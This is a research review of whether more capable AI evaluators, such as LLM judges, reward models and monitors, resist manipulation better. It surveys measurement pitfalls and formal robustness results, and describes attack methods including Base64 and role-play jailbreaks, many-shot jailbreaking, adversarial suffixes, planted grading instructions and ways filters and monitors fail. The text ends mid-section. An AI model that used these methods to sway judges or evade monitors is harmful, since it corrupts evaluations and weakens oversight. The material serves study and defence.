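# Does greater model capability make AI evaluators harder or easier to manipulate?

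## AI evaluators and how manipulation is measured

An AI evaluator is a model that judges other text or behaviour. Such models grade exam answers, rank search results, supply the rewards used to train other models, and monitor AI agents. They do work that would take human reviewers far too long. But whoever wrote the text often has a stake in the verdict, and the evaluator has to read the text to judge it. A student, for example, can add an irrelevant sentence to an essay just to raise the mark. Researchers have found conflicting results on whether more capable evaluators are harder or easier to manipulate, partly because they define "capable" differently and count successful manipulation in different ways.

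### Evaluators and the attacks on them

The most familiar evaluator is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to score, compare or verify answers. One example is PAI-Judge, which Alibaba Cloud offers through a public interface. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where the model P takes one or more samples X and a context C, which contains the instructions and criteria, and returns a result R. The judge can score a single sample (pointwise evaluation), choose between two (pairwise evaluation) or rank a larger set.

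A ranker does only this last job. Many chatbots look up documents before answering, and a ranker selects which ones the chatbot sees. A reward model produces the scores used as rewards when developers train another model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. People compared outputs, a reward model learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards outputs with a high predicted reward. A filter lets material through or blocks it, as a spam classifier does with email. A monitor reads another model's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions and flags those that look harmful. For example, a monitor might read every command a coding agent issues and alert a person when a command would send a password file to an outside address.

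Researchers have mostly studied attacks on chatbots and agents, and their terms come from that work. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. The attacker is the user, who wants something the model was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the model should process as data. The injection is indirect when a third party plants the instructions in a document, web page or tool output. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attack defeats, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

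Judge manipulation occurs when content in the evaluated text changes the verdict without changing the quality being judged. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual attacker as a "content author", such as an exam candidate or an entrant in a coding competition. This person controls only their own submission and cannot edit the judge's prompt or weights, or see a rival's answer. Signatures and encryption don't prevent this kind of attack, since the text comes from the person entitled to submit it. Some judge manipulation is also prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction in an essay to award full marks. Other attacks contain no instruction and instead use a fake chain of reasoning or a meaningless string that raises the score.

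Evidence about jailbreaks and injections matters for evaluators because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, which NIST identifies as the source of many of their weaknesses. A judge is an extreme case. Its rubric and the submission arrive as one stream of text, and it has to keep following the rubric while reading words that someone may have written to manipulate it. An agent does much the same thing when it ignores a command planted in a web page.

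The analogy is limited, partly because a judge returns a verdict and has no request to refuse. Developers train chat models extensively to refuse harmful requests, and this training could make a model very hard to jailbreak while leaving it as easy to impress as before. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for agents that use tools, found that more capable models were easier to attack, and suggested that this is because weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection works. That kind of failure doesn't protect a weak judge, since giving a high score takes no skill. A trend caused by failed execution should therefore not carry over to judges.

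NIST warns that models that screen for harmful content can also be attacked, and that their failures may correlate with those of the model they monitor. If so, a text that fools the monitored model is more likely than other texts to fool its monitor.

### What "more capable" can mean

"Capability" can mean five different things. Parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in the network, is the easiest to look up. Pretraining tokens and compute measure how much text the model learned from and how much arithmetic that took. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining, including instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and safety training. Reasoning time is the amount of intermediate text a model produces before it answers. A benchmark score measures what the finished model can do, and is closest to the everyday meaning of "capability".

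Within one model family, parameter count, training data and compute can increase together or vary separately. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 2 trillion pretraining tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model, 4 trillion for the 4-billion, 12 trillion for the 12-billion and 14 trillion for the 27-billion. Training compute grows roughly with the product of parameters and tokens, so the largest model has 27 times the parameters of the smallest and close to 190 times the compute. Because the larger models were also trained on more data, a plot of robustness against Gemma 3's parameter count also reflects differences in training data.

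The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models trained on the same data, about 36 trillion tokens, but with different post-training. The flagship went through four stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning, while the smaller models learned mainly by distillation, or imitating the outputs of larger models. A comparison between a small Qwen3 model and the flagship therefore reflects differences in training method as well as size.

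A model with fixed weights can have more than one level of capability, depending on how long it reasons. Qwen3 lets the user set a thinking budget, and a larger budget consistently improved its performance across tasks. Of the 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), six have a configurable effort setting.

Model size is a poor guide to benchmark scores when the models come from different families or generations. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model performs about as well as the previous generation's 72-billion-parameter one. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a Qwen model with 4.7 billion parameters outscored another developer's 35.5-billion-parameter model on the same eighteen tasks. The larger model was a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its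 network for each token (here about three billion parameters), so the result is less surprising than the total sizes suggest.

Released models differ in several ways at once. Compared with a small model from two years ago, this year's flagship has more parameters, more training data, newer safety training and longer reasoning. Its developers have also had two more years to collect known attacks and train against them. If the flagship resists manipulation better, the comparison alone cannot show which difference was responsible.

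### Counting a success

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that produce the result the attacker wants. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually count *goals* rather than attacks, and that a goal may count as met if any one of many tries succeeds. In one comparison, a jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the first method's score was based on 392 responses per request and the older method's on one. If each try had only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries would be 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

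The definition of a successful attack also varies. WASP, a benchmark for web agents that *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) uses, has two success rates, one for how often the injection diverted the agent at any point and one for how often the agent finished the attacker's task. A clumsy agent could be diverted often but still look secure on the second measure because it rarely finishes the task. When success means that a model wrote something harmful, the scorer is often another LLM, whose uneven errors can make two equally safe systems show attack success rates of 46% and 60%.

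For judges that accept or reject answers, researchers often report the false positive rate (FPR) instead, which is the share of worthless or wrong answers that the judge accepts. This suits attacks that submit a trick string in place of an answer. But an FPR measured under attack includes the judge's ordinary errors as well as those the trick causes, so it means little without the FPR for answers that don't contain the trick. If the FPR under attack is 25%, the errors are mostly ordinary ones if the judge already accepted 20% of wrong answers without the trick, but mostly due to manipulation if it accepted only 1%.

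ASR has the same problem, which affects comparisons between small and large models because small models make more mistakes even without an attack. Suppose that, without an attack, a small judge is right on 60 of 100 items and a large judge is right on 95. An attack then flips 30 of the small judge's correct verdicts and 38 of the large judge's.

| Measure | Small judge | Large judge | Which looks sturdier |
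|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts flipped, out of 100 items | 30 | 38 | Small |
| Flipped, as a share of verdicts correct before the attack | 30/60 = 50% | 38/95 = 40% | Large |
| All wrong verdicts under attack, out of 100 items | 70 | 43 | Large |

The small judge does better on the raw count only because it had fewer correct verdicts to lose. The conditional rate, in the middle row, corrects for this by counting only the items each judge got right without an attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) defines attack success in the same way. The bottom row assumes that the attack corrects none of the existing errors. Someone deploying the judge may care most about this figure, but it includes 40 mistakes that the small judge made without any attack.

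Published studies of AI judges use measures that include errors the judge would have made without an attack. In their pairwise tests, Li and colleagues count every case where the judge fails to prefer a good reference answer to a deliberately poor one. A judge that chose at random would register 50% on this measure with no attack. On translation tasks, their strongest attack averaged 51.06% by this measure and 94.55% by their pointwise measure, so the protocol alone changes the reported figure by more than 40 points.

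The pointwise measure takes the change in the judge's score, subtracts the change in an independent estimate of the answer's quality, and counts any positive remainder as a successful attack. The subtraction is meant to keep an attack that really improves the answer from counting as a success. But the remainder is also positive when the inserted text lowers the quality estimate and leaves the judge's score unchanged, so that item counts as manipulated too.

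Conditional rates can also mislead. The large judge's 95 correct items probably include hard ones that the small judge missed, and verdicts on hard items may be easier to overturn. Suppose that 20 of the 38 flips fall among the 60 items that both judges had right, and 18 among the other 35. The large judge's rate on the shared items is then 33%, compared with 50% for the small judge, so its overall rate of 40% understates its advantage. Reporting the shared items separately would remove this distortion but leave a smaller sample.

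### How hard the attacker tries

In a fixed attack, the tester chooses the attack in advance and runs it unchanged against every model. An adaptive attack changes in response to the model or defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Two defences that reword or mark up the prompt let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones.

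Comparing a fixed attack's success rate with a tailored attack's can reverse a result. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates injections tailored to the defence under test, tested the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro with and without a filter called PIGuard. The filter cut the success rate of a fixed attack to zero, but tailored attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. That is higher than the fixed attack's success rate without the filter, so someone comparing only those two rates could wrongly conclude that the filter made the model more vulnerable.

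Fixed attacks can also bias a comparison between small and large models, in either direction. Test sets tend to consist of attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers of newer, more capable models may have trained on those attacks. Testers also often tune an attack on a small open model and then transfer it to a large one, so only the small model faces an adaptive attack. Both practices make the large model look harder to manipulate than it is. Attacks hidden in a cipher or an unusual encoding make the small model look harder to manipulate, since a model too weak to decode the message cannot obey it.

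Even with adaptive attacks, the tester has to decide what to hold equal when comparing models, such as the number of attempts or the amount of computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Each attempt against a larger model takes more computation because the attacker has to run the model. If a small model fails after 1,000 attempts and a model ten times its size fails after 500, the small model is twice as robust measured by attempts, but the large one takes five times as much computation to break.

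Howe and colleagues found that different sizes of Qwen2.5 needed similar numbers of attack iterations to reach a given success rate, but attacking the larger ones always took more FLOPs. Counting rounds and counting FLOPs gave opposite rankings for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks that succeeded against it, labelled with the correct response. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, but more FLOPs.

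The right budget depends on the attacker. Someone who has downloaded the weights pays for compute, while someone probing a commercial service pays per query and may face a query limit. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) put the price of a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at under ten dollars, cheap enough that cost differences between models might not deter anyone. Nasr and colleagues set no tight cap on compute because they want to know whether a defence works at all. That is reasonable for testing a defence but less useful for comparing models, since an unlimited budget gives every model the same score if they all eventually fail.

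### What each kind of study can show

Studies that compare different sizes of one model family come closest to isolating the effect of scale. The best family for this is Pythia, ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens of text. But these models are weak by current standards, and a trend among them may not hold for the larger models now used as judges. Experiments that change one thing about a single model, such as its reasoning budget or its rounds of adversarial training, give the clearest evidence about cause, though only for the models and attacks they include.

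Comparisons of released models are useful for choosing between them, but the differences they find are harder to explain. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The organisers attribute this spread more to model family and training method than to raw capability.

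When a judge supplies the reward in a training run, the model being trained adapts to it over many thousands of attempts, without anyone designing an attack. These runs are therefore a good way to find out whether a loophole exists and whether optimisation finds it. They are less informative about a human attacker who gets a single submission. Incidents from real use can show that a manipulation is possible outside the laboratory, but they rarely provide a success rate because nobody records failed attempts.

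## Theoretical arguments that capability helps or hurts

There are good reasons to expect greater capability to make AI evaluators either easier or harder to manipulate. Each new ability gives an attacker something more to exploit, so manipulation could get easier as models improve. But resisting manipulation is also an ability, and it could improve too. The disagreement is mostly about which effect grows faster.

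### The attack-surface argument

The best-known version of this argument is about jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces many of them to "mismatched generalization". Pretraining uses a huge and varied body of text, while safety training uses a much smaller set of examples, so a model gains abilities that its safety training never covered. For example, a large model learns to read Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, during pretraining, but it probably never sees a harmful request written in Base64 during safety training.

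Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests taken from the developers' own safety tests. When they encoded the requests in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% and refused the rest. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, largely because it couldn't read them; 91% of its answers were neither a refusal nor an on-topic reply. GPT-4 could not reliably read ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, though Wei and colleagues thought a successor might. They also expect the number of possible attacks to grow faster than the number of abilities a model has, since attackers can combine encodings, languages and odd formats. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalization, from attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually.

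How far this argument holds depends on how narrow the safety training is, and developers can broaden it. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in Wei and colleagues' tests, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. It even refused a harmless request written in the same role-play format. But this training didn't stop the other kinds of attack, at least one of which worked for each of the 32 harmful requests. For a judge, the mismatch would be between the wide range of text it can read and the much narrower range of submissions it has learned to grade.

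Wei and colleagues' other explanation, competing objectives, covers requests that the model easily understands. Developers train a chatbot to be both helpful and safe, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing it means disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. Wei and colleagues don't expect larger models to resist this better, because the conflict probably lies in the training objective. A stronger model might even do worse, since it follows instructions more faithfully, including those that a third party has planted. But a judge's rubric is also an instruction, so a judge that follows instructions more faithfully will also keep to its rubric more closely, provided it can tell the rubric from the submission.

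Stronger models also tend to learn faster from examples in their prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, exploited this by filling the prompt with made-up exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Five such examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. If P is the probability of a harmful response, the average of −log P followed a power law:

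−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the starting level, α is the speed of in-context learning and K is a floor. A lower total means a harmful response is more likely. When Anil and colleagues fitted this law to models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones tended to have a larger α and so needed fewer examples for the same chance of a harmful response. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicates the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but results from a single model can't confirm the effect of size.

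Safety training raised C but did not reduce α, which gives less protection to a model that learns faster from examples (one with a higher α). If K is zero, bringing −log P down to some level L takes n = (C/L)^(1/α) examples, so doubling C multiplies the number of examples by 2^(1/α). With hypothetical values of α, that is a factor of four when α is 0.5 but only two when α is 1. Anil and colleagues also found power laws on ordinary tasks such as trivia questions, which suggests that developers would struggle to remove the weakness without damaging a useful ability.

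The same experiments contain some evidence that capability can also help. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. Placing a written warning before and after the prompt cut this to 2%, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. A model has to understand a warning to act on it, so comprehension helped the defender in this case.

Judges may also be less exposed to this attack than chatbots. A content author would have to fit hundreds of examples into one submission, and a length limit would prevent that. Anil and colleagues consider limiting the context undesirable because it makes a model less useful, but a limit would do little harm to a model that only marks essays.

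### The understanding argument

A stronger evaluator might be better at telling data from instructions, recognising manipulation, checking the answer itself and learning from examples of past attacks. The evidence for these abilities is uneven.

Developers wrap each piece of text a chat model reads in tags that mark its source, such as the user or a tool, which gives the model some help in telling data from instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, find that models rely more on how a text sounds than on its tag. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect which tag surrounds a text. When they put text in the style of a model's own reasoning inside user tags, the probes still classed it as the model's reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, the same as with the correct tag. In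 1,000 attacks on agents, the success rate rose from 2% where this kind of confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still be manipulated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats that separation as an open research problem, and adds that false data can corrupt what an agent does even when the agent follows no instructions in the data. The same applies to AI judges, since a fabricated citation can raise an essay's mark without telling the judge to do anything.

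Ye and colleagues argue that current defences work mainly by memorising known attack patterns. Against the six models they attacked, standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time, while a new attack that imitates a trusted source succeeded about 60% of the time. When they reworded the new attack to remove the imitated style but kept its argument the same, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Testing with fixed attacks can therefore make a newer model look more robust than it is.

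Checking the answer is probably the most useful of these abilities for a judge. If a judge can solve a maths problem, it can compare its result with the submitted one, and flattery or fake reasoning in the submission shouldn't matter. This only protects the judge on work it is able to check, and people often want a judge for work that is hard to check. The judge also has to do the checking. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%), even though the models could surely have spotted the absurdity if asked to look for it.

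The evidence that capability helps is strongest for learning from past attacks. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training and often generalised better to a kind of attack they had not trained on. Without such training, larger models did not reliably do better. A more capable model therefore makes better use of the defender's examples, but the defender still has to collect them and train the model on them.

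### A two-factor illustration

A simple model shows how the two arguments can both be right. Suppose an attack works only if the evaluator understands the payload, meaning the manipulative content, and then complies with it:

P(manipulated) = P(understands the payload) × P(complies once understood)

The table uses made-up values for three evaluators. In one version, compliance falls as capability rises. In the other, it stays at 0.9.

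| Evaluator | Understands | Complies (falling) | Manipulated (falling compliance) | Manipulated (compliance fixed at 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Middling | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.86 |

If compliance falls as capability rises, the middling evaluator is the easiest to manipulate. The weak and strong evaluators are manipulated at almost the same rate, because the weak one doesn't understand most payloads and the strong one understands them but doesn't comply. If compliance stays fixed, the manipulation rate rises at each step from weak to strong. A study that tested only the weak and middling evaluators would find an increase in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish between them. Once an evaluator understands nearly every payload, any substantial further change in the rate has to come from compliance.

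Researchers would have to measure the factors separately to distinguish the two cases. They could first send harmless requests in the same encoding or format to see what each model understands, then count compliance only among the payloads it understood. They would need several model sizes from one family, including some large enough to understand almost everything. If compliance among understood payloads stays flat across sizes, greater capability makes manipulation easier, but if it falls steeply enough, manipulation eventually becomes harder as capability increases.

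Wei and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this check. Of the 32 Base64 requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a clear response to about 3 and complied with 1. GPT-4 gave a clear response to all 32 and complied with 11. Each model complied with about a third of the requests to which it gave a clear response, so nearly all of the difference between them came from understanding, as in the fixed-compliance case. But three requests are far too few to establish a rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

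Their role-play attacks, by contrast, succeeded less often against GPT-4 than against GPT-3.5 Turbo. One attack's success rate fell from 97% of requests to 75%, and another's fell from 97% to 50%. Both models understand the plain English of these attacks, so the drop must come mostly from compliance. Compliance therefore fell for the kind of attack that safety training had probably covered and stayed about level for the kind it probably hadn't. An average over both kinds would depend mainly on how many of each the tester included.

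Trends in performance with model size have reversed before. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes tasks on which larger language models do worse, and attributes some of these results to a distractor, an easier task that resembles the real one. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on eleven such tasks and found that performance on six of them fell with size and then recovered. The proposed explanation is that small models can do neither task, medium ones do the distractor, and large ones ignore it and do the real task.

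An instruction planted in a submission works much like a distractor, and some experiments on attacked models have also found trends that change direction with size. However, the eleven tasks used to test PaLM were fixed. An adaptive attacker can switch to a new payload when the old one stops working, which could postpone the recovery at larger sizes indefinitely.

The illustration also doesn't cover some attacks, such as meaningless strings that raise a judge's score. These strings have no content to understand, so the first factor isn't clearly defined for them.

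### Formal results on data and size

A model can need far more data to become robust than to become accurate on ordinary inputs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple classification problem. Each data point has d coordinates and belongs to one of two classes, which form bell-shaped clouds around opposite centres. One labelled example is enough to classify 99% of new points correctly. If an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to ε, robust classification takes on the order of ε²√d examples, give or take a logarithmic factor, unless the shifts are very small. With 100 times as many coordinates, the learner needs about ten times as many examples. The bound holds for every learning algorithm and type of model, so using a larger network doesn't remove the need for more data.

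This partly supports the understanding argument, since more capable models have usually trained on more data. It also suggests that a judge could do very well on an ordinary benchmark before it has seen enough data to resist manipulation. Schmidt and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to resist attacks. It correctly classified about 87% of unaltered test images but only 47% of attacked ones.

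The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the problem. In a second model, where each coordinate is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value needs no extra examples. Both models assume small numerical shifts to a fixed set of coordinates. A content author can add whole paragraphs, so the specific formula has little bearing on text.

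Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate a model's robustness to its number of parameters. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the constant is small, small edits to the input can't change the output much. For a model with p parameters that closely fits n training points in d dimensions, they prove that this constant is at least on the order of √(nd/p). About n parameters are enough to fit the data, but fitting it smoothly takes about nd. Halving the lower bound takes four times as many parameters.

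Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust model for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the networks that researchers had trained robustly on it. They call the estimate highly speculative, partly because it depends on a guess about the effective dimension of the images, which is much lower than the number of pixels.

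The theorem is the nearest thing to a proof that size helps, but it shows only that models below a certain size must be fragile, and larger ones could be fragile too. The proof assumes isoperimetry, a condition under which the output of any smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a bound without that assumption and also finds that extra parameters are necessary for robustness but not sufficient. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the argument from numerical predictions to classifiers, which include judges that accept or reject answers.

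The theorem may well not apply to large language models. It covers models that fit noisy training data more closely than the noise justifies, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training earlier could avoid the bound. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model was trained on more than a thousand tokens per parameter, so it is unlikely to fit all of them that closely. Where the theorem does apply, distillation is not a practical way to avoid the bound, because a distilled model is subject to nearly the same bound as any other model of its size.

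### Formal results on prompts and filters

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model retains, however rare. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, and α is the ill-behaved component's share before any prompt arrives. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component raises its share, much as new evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. The amount depends on β, the minimum average difference between the components per sentence, which they measure by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). A prompt with this many sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour to within ε of the ill-behaved level:

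(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

If α is one in a hundred million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about 4.4 sentences. If training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only 1.4 more sentences. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's LLaMA models.

Model size doesn't appear in the formula, but capability could affect both α and β. A better-trained model might have a smaller α, which would lengthen the required prompt. It might also distinguish the two components more sharply, which would increase β and shorten the prompt. Wolf and colleagues found limited evidence of this second effect in Llama 2 13B, where β was about five times higher after reinforcement learning from human feedback than before it. They leave open whether such training generally makes suppressed behaviour easier to reach. If larger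 models also have a larger β, that would be consistent with the faster in-context learning that Anil and colleagues measured.

The mixture is a simplification, since nobody can extract the two components from a real model. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. They also scored behaviour one sentence at a time, which doesn't capture harm that only emerges over a long answer.

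The theorem does not cover behaviours with a probability of exactly zero, but this exception is of little use to judges, because a judge must be able to give high marks and the problem is giving them to the wrong answers. A protective prompt does help, because the attack length that the theorem guarantees will succeed grows in proportion to the protective prompt's length. A judge's rubric might act as such a prompt, though shorter attacks could still succeed.

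Filters can also fail when they have less computing power than the model they guard. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut.

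This formal argument is related to what Wei and colleagues call safety-capability parity, the idea that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their example is a filter that can't read Base64 and therefore can't flag a request written in it. On this view, a monitor's reliability depends on the capability gap between it and the model it watches, so a monitor could improve every year and still become less reliable if the model improves faster.

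The theorem shows only that such a model exists, not that ordinary models behave this way. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof is contrived, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial in cryptography have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The theorem also compares only running time, which is one part of capability. A small filter can do more computation by running longer, but that won't give it knowledge it lacks.

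Giving a filter as much computing power as the model it guards would not solve every problem either. Ball and colleagues prove, again assuming time-lock puzzles exist, that for every model there is another with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some measure, but which no efficient output filter can tell from the original's outputs. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. Neither the filter nor the model has direct access to the measure of harm, so the result concerns cases where harm is very hard to judge from the text. They suggest that in some of these cases, the only way to find out whether an action is harmful is to carry it out.

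## Experiments that vary model size and pretraining

Larger models resist some kinds of manipulation better than smaller ones, and other kinds worse. Which size does better also depends on whether the developers had trained the models to resist attacks. Most of the evidence comes from attacks on chatbots and text classifiers.

### Early experiments

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make chatbots say harmful things. The chatbots had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and came in four types. The first was a plain language model, and the second had a prompt containing 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The third generated 16 answers and showed the two that a preference model (a kind of reward model) scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human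 feedback (RLHF), with the preference model's score as the reward. The workers didn't know which chatbot they were talking to, and they could change tactics mid-conversation. Over 38,961 attempts, the RLHF chatbots became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other three types showed no trend.

The preference models had been trained on attacks against the largest prompted chatbot, so RLHF was the only type of training that used past attacks to train the chatbot itself. Larger chatbots may have learned more from this training. However, each RLHF chatbot was trained with a preference model of its own size, so the largest chatbot also had the largest preference model. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and about 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attempts.

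The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, included a prompt-injection task. The prompt told the model to repeat or capitalise sentences, following a few examples, and not to obey any instructions in those sentences. The last sentence contained a command. *Inverse Scaling* measured the loss on the correct continuation, which is lower when the model gives that continuation a higher probability. The smallest models did badly because they couldn't do the task. Loss then fell until training compute reached about 10²¹ FLOPs, after which it rose in every model series. At large scales, series tuned to follow instructions or act as assistants had the highest losses.

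This supports the idea that a model has to be able to follow an instruction before an attacker can exploit it. But loss is an indirect measure of manipulation, because it can rise when a model becomes more confident in the wrong answers it already gave, even if it doesn't obey any more commands than before.

The turning point is very low by current standards. Training takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter per token, so 10²¹ FLOPs is enough to train a Pythia model with about 560 million parameters. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters and an estimated 18 trillion training tokens, used about 50 times as much. It is less clear whether the trend reversed again in later models, because the contest's organisers obtained GPT-4 results for five tasks but not for this one. They expected models to keep becoming more vulnerable to injection with scale unless developers trained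 them to distinguish the parts of a prompt, for instance with special tokens. Extra examples in the prompt improved the trend on this task. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* found that, in PaLM, a single demonstration made the trend flat or U-shaped on all the inverse-scaling tasks.

### Classifiers without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues tested many more sizes, using models that do an evaluator's job. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, as classifiers. (The parameter counts are slightly below Pythia's official ones because a small classification layer replaces the model's output layer.) Two of the six tasks were to spot spam and to tell whether an IMDB film review was positive. In two more, Helpful and Harmless, the models chose the more helpful or more harmless of two chatbot conversations, as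 a pairwise judge does. Only the Pythia models did the last two, PasswordMatch and WordLength, which were simple comparisons of two strings.

All three attacks add a short string to the end of the input. RandomToken tries random strings of ten tokens until one works or the budget runs out. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with ten tokens and uses the model's gradients to find better replacements. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the most promising candidates at each step. The strings usually look like gibberish. Howe and colleagues report conditional success rates, counting only the items that a model classified correctly before the attack.

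On the film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one with 124 million parameters. On WordLength, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on the film reviews and on Harmless, but not on spam. There was no clear trend on Helpful, even though it is a very similar judging task to Harmless.

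The success rates aren't comparable between tasks. GCG ran for ten rounds on some tasks and two on others, to keep the rates away from 0% and 100%. Howe and colleagues therefore also measured how quickly an attack improves as the attacker spends more. If ρ is the success rate and κ is the attacker's compute as a share of the model's pretraining compute, they fitted

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a·log₁₀ κ + b

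When ρ is small, this is close to ρ = 10ᵇ·κᵃ, so doubling the attacker's compute multiplies the success rate by 2ᵃ. A lower *a* means extra compute helps the attacker less. For GCG against Pythia, *a* generally fell with model size on spam, film reviews, Helpful and Harmless, but it depended little on size on the two string-comparison tasks. The trend on spam reversed when the attack was BEAST, with *a* rising as models grew.

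All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so pretraining compute is proportional to size and the experiment can't separate their effects. Differences between sizes were smaller among the Qwen2.5 models. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes, and suspect that the huge pretraining dataset, much of it written by larger models, also contributed.

Size had a much more consistent effect in Howe and colleagues' one test of chatbots. They used GCG to try to make Qwen2.5-Instruct models answer harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and each larger model was more robust than the one before. They attribute this to safety training, which the Instruct models had been through and the classifiers hadn't. Larger models need fewer examples to learn from such training, as they also found with adversarial training.

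This explanation fits the RLHF result from 2022, but the two sets of models also differ in other ways. The chatbots write answers while the classifiers choose labels, and Qwen's post-training involved more than safety. The success rate counts only questions that the model refused before the attack, but this probably doesn't explain the trend. The smallest Instruct model refused only 56% of the questions, while the largest refused 98%. The questions that the smallest model refused were probably the most blatant, which should have made it look more robust than it was.

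### Jailbreaks across released models

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 chat models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They asked each model 70 harmful questions, both directly and through a range of jailbreaks. They calculated rank correlations between model size and attack success rate, which range from −1 (larger models always have lower success rates) to +1 (larger models always have higher ones), with values near 0 indicating no consistent relationship.

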